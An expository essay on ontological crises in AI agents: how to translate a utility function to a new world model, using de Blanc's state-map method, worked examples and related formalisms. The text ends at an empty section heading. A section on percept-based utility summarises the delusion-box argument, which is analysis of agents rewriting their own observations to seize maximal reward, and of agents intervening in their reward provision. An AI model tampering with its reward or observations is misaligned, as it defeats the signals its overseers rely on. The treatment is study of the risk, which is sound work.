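# What a map between world models should preserve: predictions, dynamics or causal role

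## Carrying a utility function from one world model to another

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses its actions by predicting their results and ranking them. The predictions come from a world model, which consists of a set of possible states and rules for how the states change and what the agent observes in each. The ranking comes from a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for better. In many designs the outcomes are the states of the world model, so the utility function is defined only for those states. If the agent comes to believe a different model, built from different states, it has no utilities for the states it now thinks possible.

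Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean a world model. His example is an agent with a classical model of physics whose goal is to keep some region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature in that model depends on how atoms move, so a programmer can write the goal as a function of atoms and their motions. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The goal function no longer has its inputs. The region is unchanged and the agent's thermometer still works, but the agent can no longer compute how good a state is from its own description of that state, and until it can, it cannot compare plans.

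Physicists have a quantum definition of temperature, so this particular crisis has a known solution. De Blanc wanted a more general, systematic procedure that takes two models and returns a translation between them, without relying on a physicist to supply it. He also had a practical reason for wanting agents that can run into this problem. A programmer can assign utilities by hand only to states she understands, usually those of a model she designed, and an agent permanently confined to that model would not be very powerful. A useful agent starts with a utility function defined on a model its programmers can read, and later replaces that model with a better one.

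*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) offers a human parallel. A devout Christian who loses her faith may go on helping the poor, but she has to ground that goal in something other than the Bible. The thesis also reports a standard of success from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the agent should keep optimising for the same external facts while its representation of the world changes. This aim is hard to fault, but it is little use to the agent as a test, because the agent has access to external facts only through one model or another. It can, however, compare the models' states, how those states change, and what observations they produce. The practical question is which of these features a translation should preserve.

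People seem to handle such upheavals better than de Blanc's agent would. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest in *Embedded Agency* that this is because everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, the kind that contain tables and chairs, so a radical change in our knowledge of atoms and quarks can leave our values unchanged. Someone who learns quantum mechanics still wants a warm room. De Blanc's agent lacks this protection because its goal is defined in terms of atoms. High-level values are not a general solution, though, since Demski and Garrabrant add in a footnote that they would also like an account of what happens to values when the high-level model changes.

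### The finite state model and the state map

De Blanc uses a deliberately simple world model called a finite state model, which has a finite number n of hidden states. At each time step, the agent emits an action symbol, the model enters a hidden state, and the agent receives an observation symbol. The new state depends probabilistically on the action and the previous state, and the observation depends probabilistically on the new state alone. De Blanc treats the sets of possible action and observation symbols as fixed properties of the agent's body, so rival models share the same inputs and outputs and can differ only in their hidden states and probabilities.

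The model consists of two kinds of matrix. Each action x has an n × n transition matrix Tˣ, whose column j lists the probabilities of each next state when the agent takes action x in state j. A single observation matrix A has a row for each observation symbol, and its column j lists the probabilities of each observation in state j. Every column sums to 1. A subscript 0 marks the matrices of the old model, over which the programmer defined the utility function, and a subscript 1 marks those of the new model, which the agent now believes. De Blanc expects that a real agent would spread its belief over many models and would have translated its utility function to all of them before anyone turned it on, but two models are enough to pose the problem.

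A state map φ assigns each state of the new model to a state of the old one. If U is the old utility function, the agent can evaluate a new state by applying U to the old state that φ assigns to it. This defines a utility function on the new model, written U∘φ and read "U after φ".

The map runs from new states to old ones, which may look backwards because the agent is moving from the old model to the new one. This direction gives every new state exactly one image in the old model, and the new state takes that image's utility. If the map ran from old states to new ones, some new states would have no utility whenever the new model had more states than the old, because no old state would map to them. And if two old states with different utilities mapped to the same new state, that state would inherit two conflicting utilities.

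Often no single old state matches a new state well, so De Blanc lets φ be a stochastic state map, which returns a probability distribution over old states. With n₀ old states and n₁ new ones, φ is an n₀ × n₁ matrix, again with columns that sum to 1. The utility of a new state is the average of the old utilities, weighted by the probabilities in its column. For example, an old model of a room might have two states, cold (utility 0) and warm (utility 1), and a new model might have three, cold, mild and warm. If φ sends cold to cold and warm to warm, and splits mild evenly between the two, the translated utilities are 0, 0.5 and 1. If the agent gives the three new states probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, its expected utility is 0.6. It gets the same result by translating its belief into 0.4 cold and 0.6 warm and then applying the old utilities. The two methods always agree, so the agent can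 translate either its beliefs or its values and reach the same decision.

The one-half in the example, like the other entries of φ, is a weight for averaging utilities. These weights happen to obey the arithmetic of probability, but they do not seem to express either kind of uncertainty that De Blanc distinguishes: uncertainty about which model is correct, and uncertainty about which state the world is in within a model. The one-half does not express doubt about whether the room is really cold or really warm in the old sense, because an agent that has given up the old model no longer thinks there is such a fact.

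Since a map may be only roughly right, one also needs a measure of roughness. De Blanc's rule for building the map uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how badly a probability distribution Q approximates another distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

The sum runs over all outcomes i. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are equal, and it is infinite if Q gives probability zero to an outcome that P allows. It also depends on which distribution is treated as the true one. With natural logarithms, approximating a fair coin by one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time gives a divergence of about 0.51, while approximating the 90 per cent coin by the fair one gives about 0.37. To compare two matrices, de Blanc calculates the divergence between each pair of corresponding columns and adds the results.

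### Utility over percepts alone

A designer could avoid the crisis altogether by defining utility over the agent's observations, or percepts, instead of hidden states, because the set of possible observations stays the same when the model changes. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run exactly, works like this. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, each input to the agent consists of an ordinary observation and a reward, and the goal is to maximise the expected sum of future rewards. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that, because the environment is unknown, AIXI averages over every computable environment consistent with what it has perceived so far. These environments may have very different inner workings, but AIXI can apply the same goal to all of them because each one supplies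 a reward on the input channel.

De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about the changes it makes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. An agent that cares about the proxy has a reason to tamper with whatever produces it. Ring and Orseau formalize this worry in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent rewrite its own observations before they arrive. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent expects an average reward of r̄ if it leaves the box alone, and it believes with probability P that the box exists. Programming the box to deliver a constant reward of 1 is worth at least P, and leaving it alone is worth at most 1 − P(1 − r̄). The agent will therefore use the box once P passes 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds for an agent that averages 0.5. Ring and Orseau argue that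 agents rewarded for reaching an observable goal, or for predicting their next observation, would use the box as well. Of the four kinds of agent they consider, only the one that seeks surprising observations would not consistently use it. They present these results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems, though the reward case needs little more than the arithmetic above.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* considers an agent that learns about its goal through observation, and concludes that it can never distinguish a message about its goal from what the message describes. If a large reward is meant to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was the satisfactory thing, and no further evidence can refute that interpretation.

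Reward is only one way to score percepts. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to any continuous utility function over whole histories of actions and percepts, which gives the designer far more freedom than a reward channel does. But any such function must still give the same value to two situations that produce the same history, however much they differ in ways the agent doesn't observe.

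Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, instead treats the history as evidence about hidden states and defines utility on those states. The agent first infers the most probable model from its history. It then computes the utility of a history h by averaging a utility u(h, z) over the possible sequences z of hidden states, weighting each sequence by its probability given h and the model. The result is still a function of the history, but it depends on what the agent believes about the world, so a fake observation that the agent recognises as fake does not raise it. Hibbard supports the design with two simple examples but offers no general proof.

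Defining utilities on hidden states is difficult because those states belong to a model the agent has yet to learn. Hibbard proposes writing the utility function as specifications that the agent must match to structures in whatever model it ends up with, and he grants that the match may fail. This is another form of de Blanc's problem, since avoiding delusion seems to require utilities on hidden states, and those utilities require a way to find the right states again after the model changes.

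### What a good map might keep

Three criteria for a good state map have some claim to be the right one.

- A map is prediction-preserving if both models forecast the same observations once φ has translated the state.
- It is dynamics-preserving if translating a state and then moving one step gives the same result as moving one step and then translating, which in matrix form is T₀ˣφ = φT₁ˣ for every action x.
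- It is causal-role-preserving if it also commutes with interventions on the models' inner variables, where an intervention do(X=x) sets the variable X to the value x from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes.

Pairs of models that no observation can distinguish show how these differ. *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning using Hidden Markov Models* (2022) states that two models are observationally equivalent if they assign the same probability to every sequence of observations, of any length, given any sequence of actions.

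Checking it takes one ingredient that de Blanc's finite state model lacks, a probability distribution over the starting state. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (2018) includes one in an otherwise similar structure. (A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard name for this kind of model; the version in that paper leaves out the usual reward function.) Write b for the starting distribution, as a column of probabilities, and D(o) for the diagonal matrix that holds the probability of observation o in each state. The probability of seeing o and then o′, after taking action x and then action y, is the sum of the entries of

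D(o′) Tʸ D(o) Tˣ b

Read from the right, the expression starts from b, moves one step under x, keeps only the share of probability that fits o, moves one step under y, and keeps the share that fits o′. Longer sequences add more pairs of factors on the left. Equivalence means that these sums agree for every sequence. Models with different numbers of hidden states can be equivalent, because matrices of quite different sizes can produce the same sums.

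Such pairs also appear in work on learning models from data. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) takes a model with an action called "float" and alters the action's transition matrix so that states can jump between the two ends of a graph. It proves that the distribution over observations stays the same whatever actions the agent takes, so even unlimited data would not reveal which transition matrix was the true one.

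*Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) defines a stronger and a weaker form of equivalence between models. Two models are globally equivalent if they agree on every history, and equivalent relative to a policy (a rule for choosing actions) if they agree on every history that policy can generate. In either case, an agent that follows the policy learns nothing about which model is right, because each observation has the same probability under both. The odds it assigns to the two models stay at their prior value, however much data it collects.

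Exact equivalence is an artificial picture of an ontological crisis. If two models predict the same observations, an agent needs some reason other than evidence, perhaps simplicity, to switch from one to the other. In most crises the agent switches because the new model predicts better. De Blanc's agent believes its new model to be "more accurate", and quantum physics was accepted because it correctly predicted measurements that classical physics got wrong. When two models predict different observations, no map can make them agree everywhere, and a poor translation might result from the map or from the old model's errors. Exact equivalence rules out those errors, so any remaining trouble must come from differences inside the models. A criterion that works for equivalent models may still do badly when predictions differ, so this test is better at revealing a criterion's faults than at confirming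 that it works.

W. V. O. Quine raised a related difficulty about languages. In his example, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes it, a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. A translator may render the word as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit-part", and since each is present whenever the other is, the speaker's behaviour supports both equally. Quine held that the problem extends to whole theories, and that it differs from underdetermination, the familiar point that the same evidence can fit several theories. A translator who has settled on a theory of the world and matched all of a speaker's observation sentences may still be free to attribute either of two empirically equivalent theories to the speaker. Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which translation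 is correct, only practical reasons for preferring one. Critics such as Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor have disputed the argument about "gavagai", and Noam Chomsky saw nothing in the case of translation beyond ordinary underdetermination. Like Quine's translator, an agent in an ontological crisis has already chosen its new model but must still decide what the old terms should mean in it.

### Three test cases

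Each of the following pairs of models is observationally equivalent, and each is small enough to work through by hand.

In the duplicate-state case, the old model has two states, g with utility 1 and h with utility 0. Both are absorbing, meaning the world stays in its current state whatever the agent does, and both produce the same single observation with certainty. The new model has one state, k, which is also absorbing and produces the same observation. Every T₀ˣ is therefore the 2 × 2 identity matrix and A₀ is the row (1, 1), while every T₁ˣ and A₁ equal 1. A stochastic map from new to old is a single column (p, 1 − p), so the translated utility of k is p.

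Newtonian mechanics provides a real pair of this sort. If space is absolute, a universe at rest and the same universe drifting at constant speed are different states, but no process inside the universe can change or detect the drift. In a theory without absolute space, they are the same state. An agent that valued absolute rest would face the duplicate-state case if it adopted that theory. A percept-based agent could not have held this preference, because g and h produce identical histories.

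**The common-cause case.** Two variables, X1 and X2, take the values 0 and 1, and the agent observes both. Model A also contains a fair coin C, which is a latent variable (one the agent does not observe directly). X1 and X2 each independently copy the coin with probability 0.9 and otherwise take the opposite value. They match if both copy the coin or both fail to, which has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Model B has no coin. X1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and X2 copies X1 with probability 0.82. The table splits the probabilities of model A by the value of the coin.

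| X1, X2 | Model A, with C = 1 | Model A, with C = 0 | Model A, total | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.405 | 0.005 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1, 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0, 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0, 0 | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The two right-hand columns are equal, so the agent can't learn which model is true by watching X1 and X2, however many independent rounds it sees. But model A has eight states, one for each combination of the coin and the two observations, and model B has only four. If model A is the old model, its utility function may depend on the coin, say 1 for C = 1 and 0 for C = 0, and model B has no variable called C. A state map has to assign a value to each of model B's four states using a utility function that the programmer defined for the coin.

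In the lamp case, a latch X is either 0 or 1 and never changes. A lamp Y, off at 0 and on at 1, starts equal to X. The lamp's next value is the latch's current value in the follower model and the lamp's own current value in the keeper model. The agent can watch the latch and the lamp but cannot affect either, and both models give the same probability to each starting value of the latch.

| Latch, lamp | Next state, follower model | Next state, keeper model | Ever reached? |
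|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | yes |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | no |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | no |

Because the lamp starts out equal to the latch, the world is always in one of the two states where they match, and in those states the models have identical transitions. The models' transitions differ in the states where the latch and lamp don't match. If something from outside forces the lamp off while the latch is at 1, the lamp is on again one step later in the follower model but stays off permanently in the keeper model.

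The equivalence here depends on what the agent can do. If the agent also had a switch that turned the lamp off, with the same immediate effect in both models, the models would no longer be globally equivalent, because pressing it once with the latch at 1 would distinguish them. They would still be equivalent relative to any policy that never presses the switch. The four states have the same names in both models, so one candidate for the state map is the identity, which sends each pair of values to itself. Another candidate sends every state of the new model to one of the two states where latch and lamp match.

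## De Blanc's 2011 rule for building the map

The lamp case has two candidate maps, and the agent needs a way to choose between them. De Blanc scores each candidate and picks the one with the lowest score.

De Blanc starts with three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so relabelling the states makes no difference. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that renaming the states of one turns it into the other, φ should be that renaming. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be a renaming. De Blanc admits that the isomorphic case may seem irrelevant, since an agent has no need to switch to a model identical to its own. He includes it as a special case of near-isomorphism. He expects near-isomorphism in practice because both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble reality and therefore resemble the other.

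That reasoning has two weaknesses. Two models can predict equally well and still have very different hidden states. In the common-cause case, for example, one model has eight states and the other has four. "Nearly isomorphic" also has no definite meaning without a measure of nearness, and most of de Blanc's rule consists of choosing that measure.

### The cost of a map

An isomorphism has an inverse, so de Blanc looks for two maps at once, φ from new states to old and another from old states to new. He "fancifully" writes the second map as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse. This second map is an n₁ × n₀ matrix whose columns sum to 1.

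With both maps, each model can simulate the other. To predict the result of action x in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model with φ, move one step there with T₀ˣ, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. De Blanc borrows this idea from bisimulation, a computer-science notion of two systems that can match each other's every step. The best pair of maps makes the sum of these four quantities as small as possible:

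- Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ), which measures how badly the old model simulates the new model's transitions.
- D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ), which measures how badly the old model predicts the observations in each new state.
- Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹), which measures how badly the new model simulates the old model's transitions.
- D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹), which measures how badly the new model predicts the observations in each old state.

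D is the KL divergence summed over columns. It treats the models' own matrices, T and A, as the true distributions and the translated matrices as approximations. The divergence for a pair of maps is therefore infinite if any translated prediction gives probability zero to something that has positive probability in the model's own matrix.

The formula printed in de Blanc's paper differs slightly from the list above. It compares A₁ with φ⁻¹A₀φ and A₀ with φA₁φ⁻¹, but these products generally don't exist. A₀ has one row for each observation symbol and φ⁻¹ has one column for each old state, so φ⁻¹A₀ is defined only if those numbers happen to be equal. His own example has three observations and four old states. The list follows his prose instead, where he writes that A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀, which gives matrices of the right sizes.

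The two terms of the rule that contain A compare the observations the models predict. The other two compare how states change, and each includes a separate contribution from every action. The rule therefore mixes the prediction-preserving and dynamics-preserving criteria, with no principle to set the balance between them.

The agent uses φ⁻¹ only during the search and needs only φ to translate its utilities. The LessWrong wiki entry *Ontological Crisis* describes the method as mapping old ontologies into new ones, which is the direction of φ⁻¹.

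### The corridor

De Blanc tested the rule on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and stays put if it tries to walk past an end. It sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks the agent should still go to the right end. He can just about imagine it stopping one cell short, because the corridor is longer than expected, but finds any other answer counterintuitive.

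No map translates this corridor exactly. Suppose one did, so that A₀φ = A₁ and T₀ᴿφ = φT₁ᴿ, where R is the action of moving right. The agent sees the left end in new cell 1, and old cell 1 is the only old state with that observation, so φ must send new cell 1 to old cell 1 with certainty. Moving right three times in both models then shows that φ must send new cells 2, 3 and 4 to old cells 2, 3 and 4 respectively. This contradicts A₀φ = A₁, because the agent sees the right end in old cell 4 but neither end in new cell 4.

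The quantity De Blanc's rule minimizes can't reach zero either. After a move to the right, the new model can be in any of four cells and the old model in any of three. The matrix T₁ᴿ therefore has rank 4 (four independent columns), while φ⁻¹T₀ᴿφ has rank at most 3, so the two can't be equal.

De Blanc looked for the least bad pair by hill-climbing, a search that starts from random matrices and keeps making small changes that lower the cost. Such a search can get stuck in a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse but a distant solution would be better. His program found several of these. The best φ from ten runs was:

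| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map sends the new end cells to the old end cells and their neighbours to the old neighbours, and it splits the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells. With a utility of 1 at the old right end and 0 elsewhere, the translated utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, as de Blanc wanted. The map also handles a more graded goal sensibly, translating old utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right into roughly 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

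Putting the reported matrices into the formula, with natural logarithms, gives a total of about 6.9. The observation terms contribute only about 0.02, so almost all of the remaining misfit comes from the transition terms. The search seems to have stopped slightly early. The reported φ⁻¹ sends old cell 2 to the left end with probability 0.014, and moving that probability to new cell 3 would lower the total by about 0.07.

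De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is accurate for the old cells, each of which returns to itself with probability at least 0.85, but it overstates the recovery of the new middle cell. That cell returns to itself with probability 0.276 and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours.

The corridor is an easy test because the agent can see the right end. If its utility had been defined over percepts, it would not have needed a map.

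### Duplicate states

In the duplicate-state case, observations don't help build the map. The map φ is the column (p, 1 − p), where p is the weight on g, the old state with utility 1. The second map, φ⁻¹, must be the row (1, 1), because g and h can only map to k.

Three of the four terms are zero whatever p is. The exception is the one that tests how well the new model simulates the old model's transitions. For each action, T₀ˣ has the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), while φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ has the column (p, 1 − p) twice. The divergence is −log p for g's column and −log(1 − p) for h's, so each action adds a cost of

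−log p − log(1 − p)

This is smallest at p = 1/2, where it equals 2 log 2, or about 1.39. The rule therefore gives k a utility of 1/2, the average of the two old utilities. The dynamics-preserving condition T₀ˣφ = φT₁ˣ holds for every p here, so it would not have singled out p = 1/2. The quantity de Blanc minimizes does single it out, because it includes a simulation of the old model by the new one, and a model with one state can't represent which of two states the world started in.

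The best argument for 1/2 is symmetry. Swapping g and h leaves the old model's structure unchanged, so structure alone gives no reason to favour either. But the programmer did favour one of them when she wrote the utility function, and the rule doesn't use that function to choose the map.

The average also depends on how finely she divided the world into states. Suppose she had split g into two absorbing states, each with utility 1 and the same observation as before. The quantity to minimize for each action would then be −log p₁ − log p₂ − log p₃. This is smallest when each probability is one-third, so the utility of k would rise to 2/3 even though neither the world nor her preferences had changed.

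The choice of KL divergence also affects the answer for k. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a LessWrong discussion from 2011, one commenter asked why de Blanc had used it and worried about its asymmetry. Swapping the old and new models doesn't change the total, because the rule adds the divergences for translation in both directions and the swap only exchanges φ and φ⁻¹. But if the translated columns counted as true and the model's own columns as approximations, the total would be infinite for every value of p. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, gives 1 − p for g's column and p for h's. These always add up to 1, so k could have any utility from 0 to 1 with the same total.

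A more natural weight might be the agent's own belief. If the agent was 90 per cent confident that the world was in g, setting p to 0.9 would leave its expected utility unchanged at 0.9. De Blanc's rule can't do this, because a finite state model has no starting distribution. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* (niplav, 2024) restates the rule in a form that does have one. It uses Markov decision processes, models in which the agent sees the state directly, and it replaces the observation terms with comparisons of the two models' starting distributions. If g has starting probability q and the agent has m actions, then under de Blanc's convention about which distribution counts as true, the cost in the duplicate-state case is least at

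p = (m + q) / (2m + 1)

With q = 0.9, this gives about 0.63 for an agent with one action and 0.52 for an agent with ten, even though none of the actions does anything. The starting belief has only a partial effect on p, and that effect shrinks as the number of actions grows.

I can find no argument here that 1/2 is the correct utility of k. It is a reasonable compromise for an agent that must assign some number, but it depends on the description of the old model and the choice of divergence as much as on what the programmer wanted.

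### States that never occur

The cost function has a column for every state and weights all columns equally, even those for states the world never enters. This has an odd result in the lamp case. Suppose the keeper model is the old one and the follower model is the new one, the agent has a single action that does nothing, and the old utility is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. Since the models agree about every state that ever occurs, the identity seems the obvious choice for both maps.

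The divergence is infinite because, in the two states where the latch and lamp don't match, each model assigns probability 1 to a next state that has probability 0 in the other.

Any pair of maps with a finite cost must also distort at least one of the states that do occur. In the old model, the state with latch 1 and lamp 0 persists. The simulation translates this state into the new model and moves one step, which always leads to a state where the latch and lamp match. So φ must send some matched state back to the mismatched one with nonzero probability.

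Among maps that preserve the latch's value, the pair that best satisfies de Blanc's rule has a φ that sends (latch 1, lamp 1) to itself with probability about 0.70 and to (latch 1, lamp 0) with probability about 0.30. A lit lamp is then worth 0.70 instead of 1, and the unlit lamp that goes with latch 0 is worth 0.30 instead of 0. The agent still prefers the lamp on, but the difference has shrunk from 1 to about 0.4 because of two states that the world never enters. If the agent had several goals, the lamp would carry less weight relative to any goal that the translation left intact.

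Weighting each column by how often its state occurs would reduce the identity map's error to zero. It would also leave φ undetermined for the two mismatched states, since their columns would have zero weight.

### Limits and replies

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. It works only for finite state models, and it assumes the agent keeps the same sensors and motors. He leaves open how to handle continuous models and time steps of different lengths, and how to search efficiently for maps between large models with internal structure. He also suggests another version of the problem, in which the agent has a single model with utilities for only some of its states and must generalise them to the rest.

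niplav adds that de Blanc's description of the search is too vague to show how quickly the work grows with the size of the models. There is also a limit on what the agent can want. If each state has a fixed reward and the agent adds the rewards up, two histories that visit the same states in a different order get the same total, so the agent can't prefer to have the good state earlier. On the other hand, the method needs no prior knowledge of how the models' states correspond, because it infers the map from their behaviour.

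Some readers doubt that an agent would often need to do this. The evidence that persuades a scientist to adopt a new theory usually also shows how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for combining velocities, which made its relation to Newtonian mechanics clear. niplav's alternative procedure takes such a correspondence as given. In its example, an agent that prefers land animals to air animals, and air animals to water animals, learns that "land animals" are half mammals and half insects. The procedure transfers the old preferences to the new categories in proportion, then repairs any resulting cycles. It runs in polynomial time, which de Blanc's search may not, but it only works if someone supplies the correspondence.

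Another critic, commenting in the 2011 LessWrong discussion, argued that changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical problems that looking for a specific algorithm was "doomed or at least highly premature", and wondered whether de Blanc meant the proposal seriously. De Blanc had said he wanted to open the subject rather than close it, so the two may disagree less than the comment suggests.

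*Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Wei Dai, 2012) is more ambivalent about whether a principled translation exists. Many people, he notes, dislike moral arbitrariness and would accept only a principled way of translating their values. He suspects that there may not be one, because evolution made human world models a hodgepodge. The arbitrary 1/2 in the duplicate-state case is a small example of the arbitrariness he fears. Yet he also hopes that some generic algorithm might take an agent from any ontology to any other, and so settle many ethical problems at once. He thinks people currently avoid the translation by keeping their old models and values and consulting the new physics only when they need a better prediction.

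One objection is that the agent might never change models at all. Suppose its designers define both its utility function and its prior (the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before seeing any evidence) over the same set of possible worlds. Evidence can then only shift probability within that set, so the agent never abandons its ontology. It either becomes increasingly confused or, if the set is rich enough, finds a world that accounts for what it sees. Its utility function still applies in both cases. For instance, an agent limited to classical physics might conclude that its observations come from a classical computer simulating quantum mechanics. Its goal about temperature would then concern the atoms of that computer, which is not what its programmers intended.

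The objection is right about agents of this kind, but they still need the map. De Blanc's plan to translate the utility function to every model before the agent is turned on already suits an agent with a fixed prior. The agent's designers would need a φ for each model, and they would have to choose it before they knew which model the evidence would favour.

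## Preserving predictions

Every model predicts the agent's observations in the same symbols, so designers who must choose a map for every possible model in advance can at least rely on those observations. How strict the prediction-preserving criterion is depends on which predictions must agree.

### From one look to every test

The weakest version, observation matching, concerns only what the agent sees in its current state. It requires A₀φ = A₁, meaning that the old model gives each observation the same probability in the translated state as the new model does in the original state.

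Suppose the old and new models are the same corridor of four cells, so the right map is the identity. Unlike in de Blanc's corridor, the two ends look alike. The agent sees a wall in cells 1 and 4 and open floor in cells 2 and 3. The identity satisfies observation matching, but so does a map that swaps cells 1 and 4 and leaves the others unchanged. If the agent's goal was to stand at the right end, translating it with the second map would make the agent walk to the left end and stay there.

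The test "move right, then look" rules out the swapped map, which sends new cell 1 to old cell 4. A step right from new cell 1 takes the agent to open floor, but a step right from old cell 4 leaves it at the wall.

| Cell | Sees now | Sees after a step right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | wall | floor |
| 2 | floor | floor |
| 3 | floor | wall |
| 4 | wall | wall |

No two rows are the same, so the identity is the only deterministic map that preserves predictions for both the current view and this one experiment. Stochastic maps fail too, because a mixture of cells 1 and 4, for example, would predict a wall after the step with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, but the true probability is always 0 or 1.

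Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, call an experiment of this kind a test. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of getting those observations, in order, if the agent takes those actions. They remark that if we knew the outcome of every possible test, we would know everything there is to know about the system. For each test t they define an outcome vector u(t), which lists the test's probability from every hidden state. Forecast matching, the full version of the criterion, consists of observation matching plus the condition

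u₁(t) = u₀(t)φ for every test t

There are infinitely many tests, but a designer has to check only a few. Littman and colleagues give a search that builds tests one step at a time and keeps a test only if its outcome vector is linearly independent of those already kept. In a model with n states, the search stops with at most n tests, none longer than n steps, and the outcome vector of any other test is a weighted sum of theirs. To check a map φ, the designer can treat the two models as a single model with n₀ + n₁ states and no transitions between the two parts. If φ matches the outcomes of the tests that the search finds in this combined model, it matches the outcomes of all other tests, because the condition is linear in the outcomes.

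Some systems need long tests. In Littman and colleagues' example, five states lie in a row. A "float" action moves the system one step left or right at random, and a "reset" action sends it to the rightmost state. The agent observes 1 if it resets when the system is already in the rightmost state, and 0 otherwise. Floating once therefore reveals nothing. The search finds five tests, and the longest is three floats followed by a reset.

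The agent's available actions also affect what tests can reveal. If the agent in the four-cell corridor had only one action, a step in a random direction, it would have an even chance of seeing a wall after each step, whichever cell it started from. Any map that sent wall cells to wall cells and floor cells to floor cells would then satisfy forecast matching, and the agent could no longer use the criterion to decide which end to prefer.

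### Matching a distribution over features

A third version, distribution matching, drops the special role of observations. It comes from Stuart Armstrong's generalised models. Each model has a set F of features and a weighting Q. A feature is a name with a set of possible values, such as "room empty?" with true and false, or "room temperature" with the positive numbers. A world assigns values to the features. It may give a feature several values, or none, as with the temperature of a room that doesn't exist. Q gives weights to worlds, and the weights are probabilities if they add up to 1.

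To translate between two generalised models, one chooses a relation r that links each world in one model to the worlds in the other that might describe the same situation. If E0 is a set of old worlds, r(E0) is the set of new worlds with a link to at least one of them, and r⁻¹ does the same in the other direction. The relation is a morphism, the mathematical term for a structure-respecting map, if

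Q0(E0) ≤ Q1(r(E0)) and Q1(E1) ≤ Q0(r⁻¹(E1))

for every set E0 of old worlds and every set E1 of new ones. The intuition is that probability flows along the links. Whatever probability E0 holds must end up somewhere in r(E0), which may also receive some from outside E0, so r(E0) must hold at least as much.

When mapping a set of worlds to the other model and back returns exactly the same set, the two inequalities imply that the set and its counterpart have equal probability. For example, suppose the old worlds are temperatures of a gas and the new worlds are arrangements of its atoms, each linked to the temperature it produces. Then "above 20 degrees" must have the same probability in both models.

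A morphism also guarantees, at least for finite models, that the probability can be divided among linked pairs of worlds so that the shares of each world's pairs add up to that world's probability. Dividing a pair's share by the probability of its new world gives an entry of a stochastic state map. There may be many ways to divide the probability. For example, a relation that links every old world to every new one is a morphism if the two models have the same total probability. If each model has two equally likely worlds, that relation allows a map that pairs them in either order.

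A category theorist who examined the formalism pointed out that Q records only a model's input-output behaviour, so two sets of equations that make the same predictions produce the same generalised model. The critic approved of this, because writing the equations into the model would require choosing a notation, which would limit the models one could express. The critic objected to the morphisms because they treat a link as either present or absent, while features usually constrain each other only with some probability, which is why a single relation can allow many maps. The critic suggested replacing the relation with a joint distribution over pairs of worlds, but warned that this might not work when Q covers only some sets of worlds.

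A bigger difficulty arises when the models disagree. If the old model gives rain a probability of 0.5 and the new one 0.8, linking rain to rain and dry to dry is not a morphism, because 0.8 is more than 0.5. Armstrong tried several looser conditions, but in the critic's view none of them captured even an ordinary update on evidence, and nobody had yet identified the right class of morphisms. This gap is serious because most ontological crises involve such a disagreement.

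### The case for keeping only what tests can reveal

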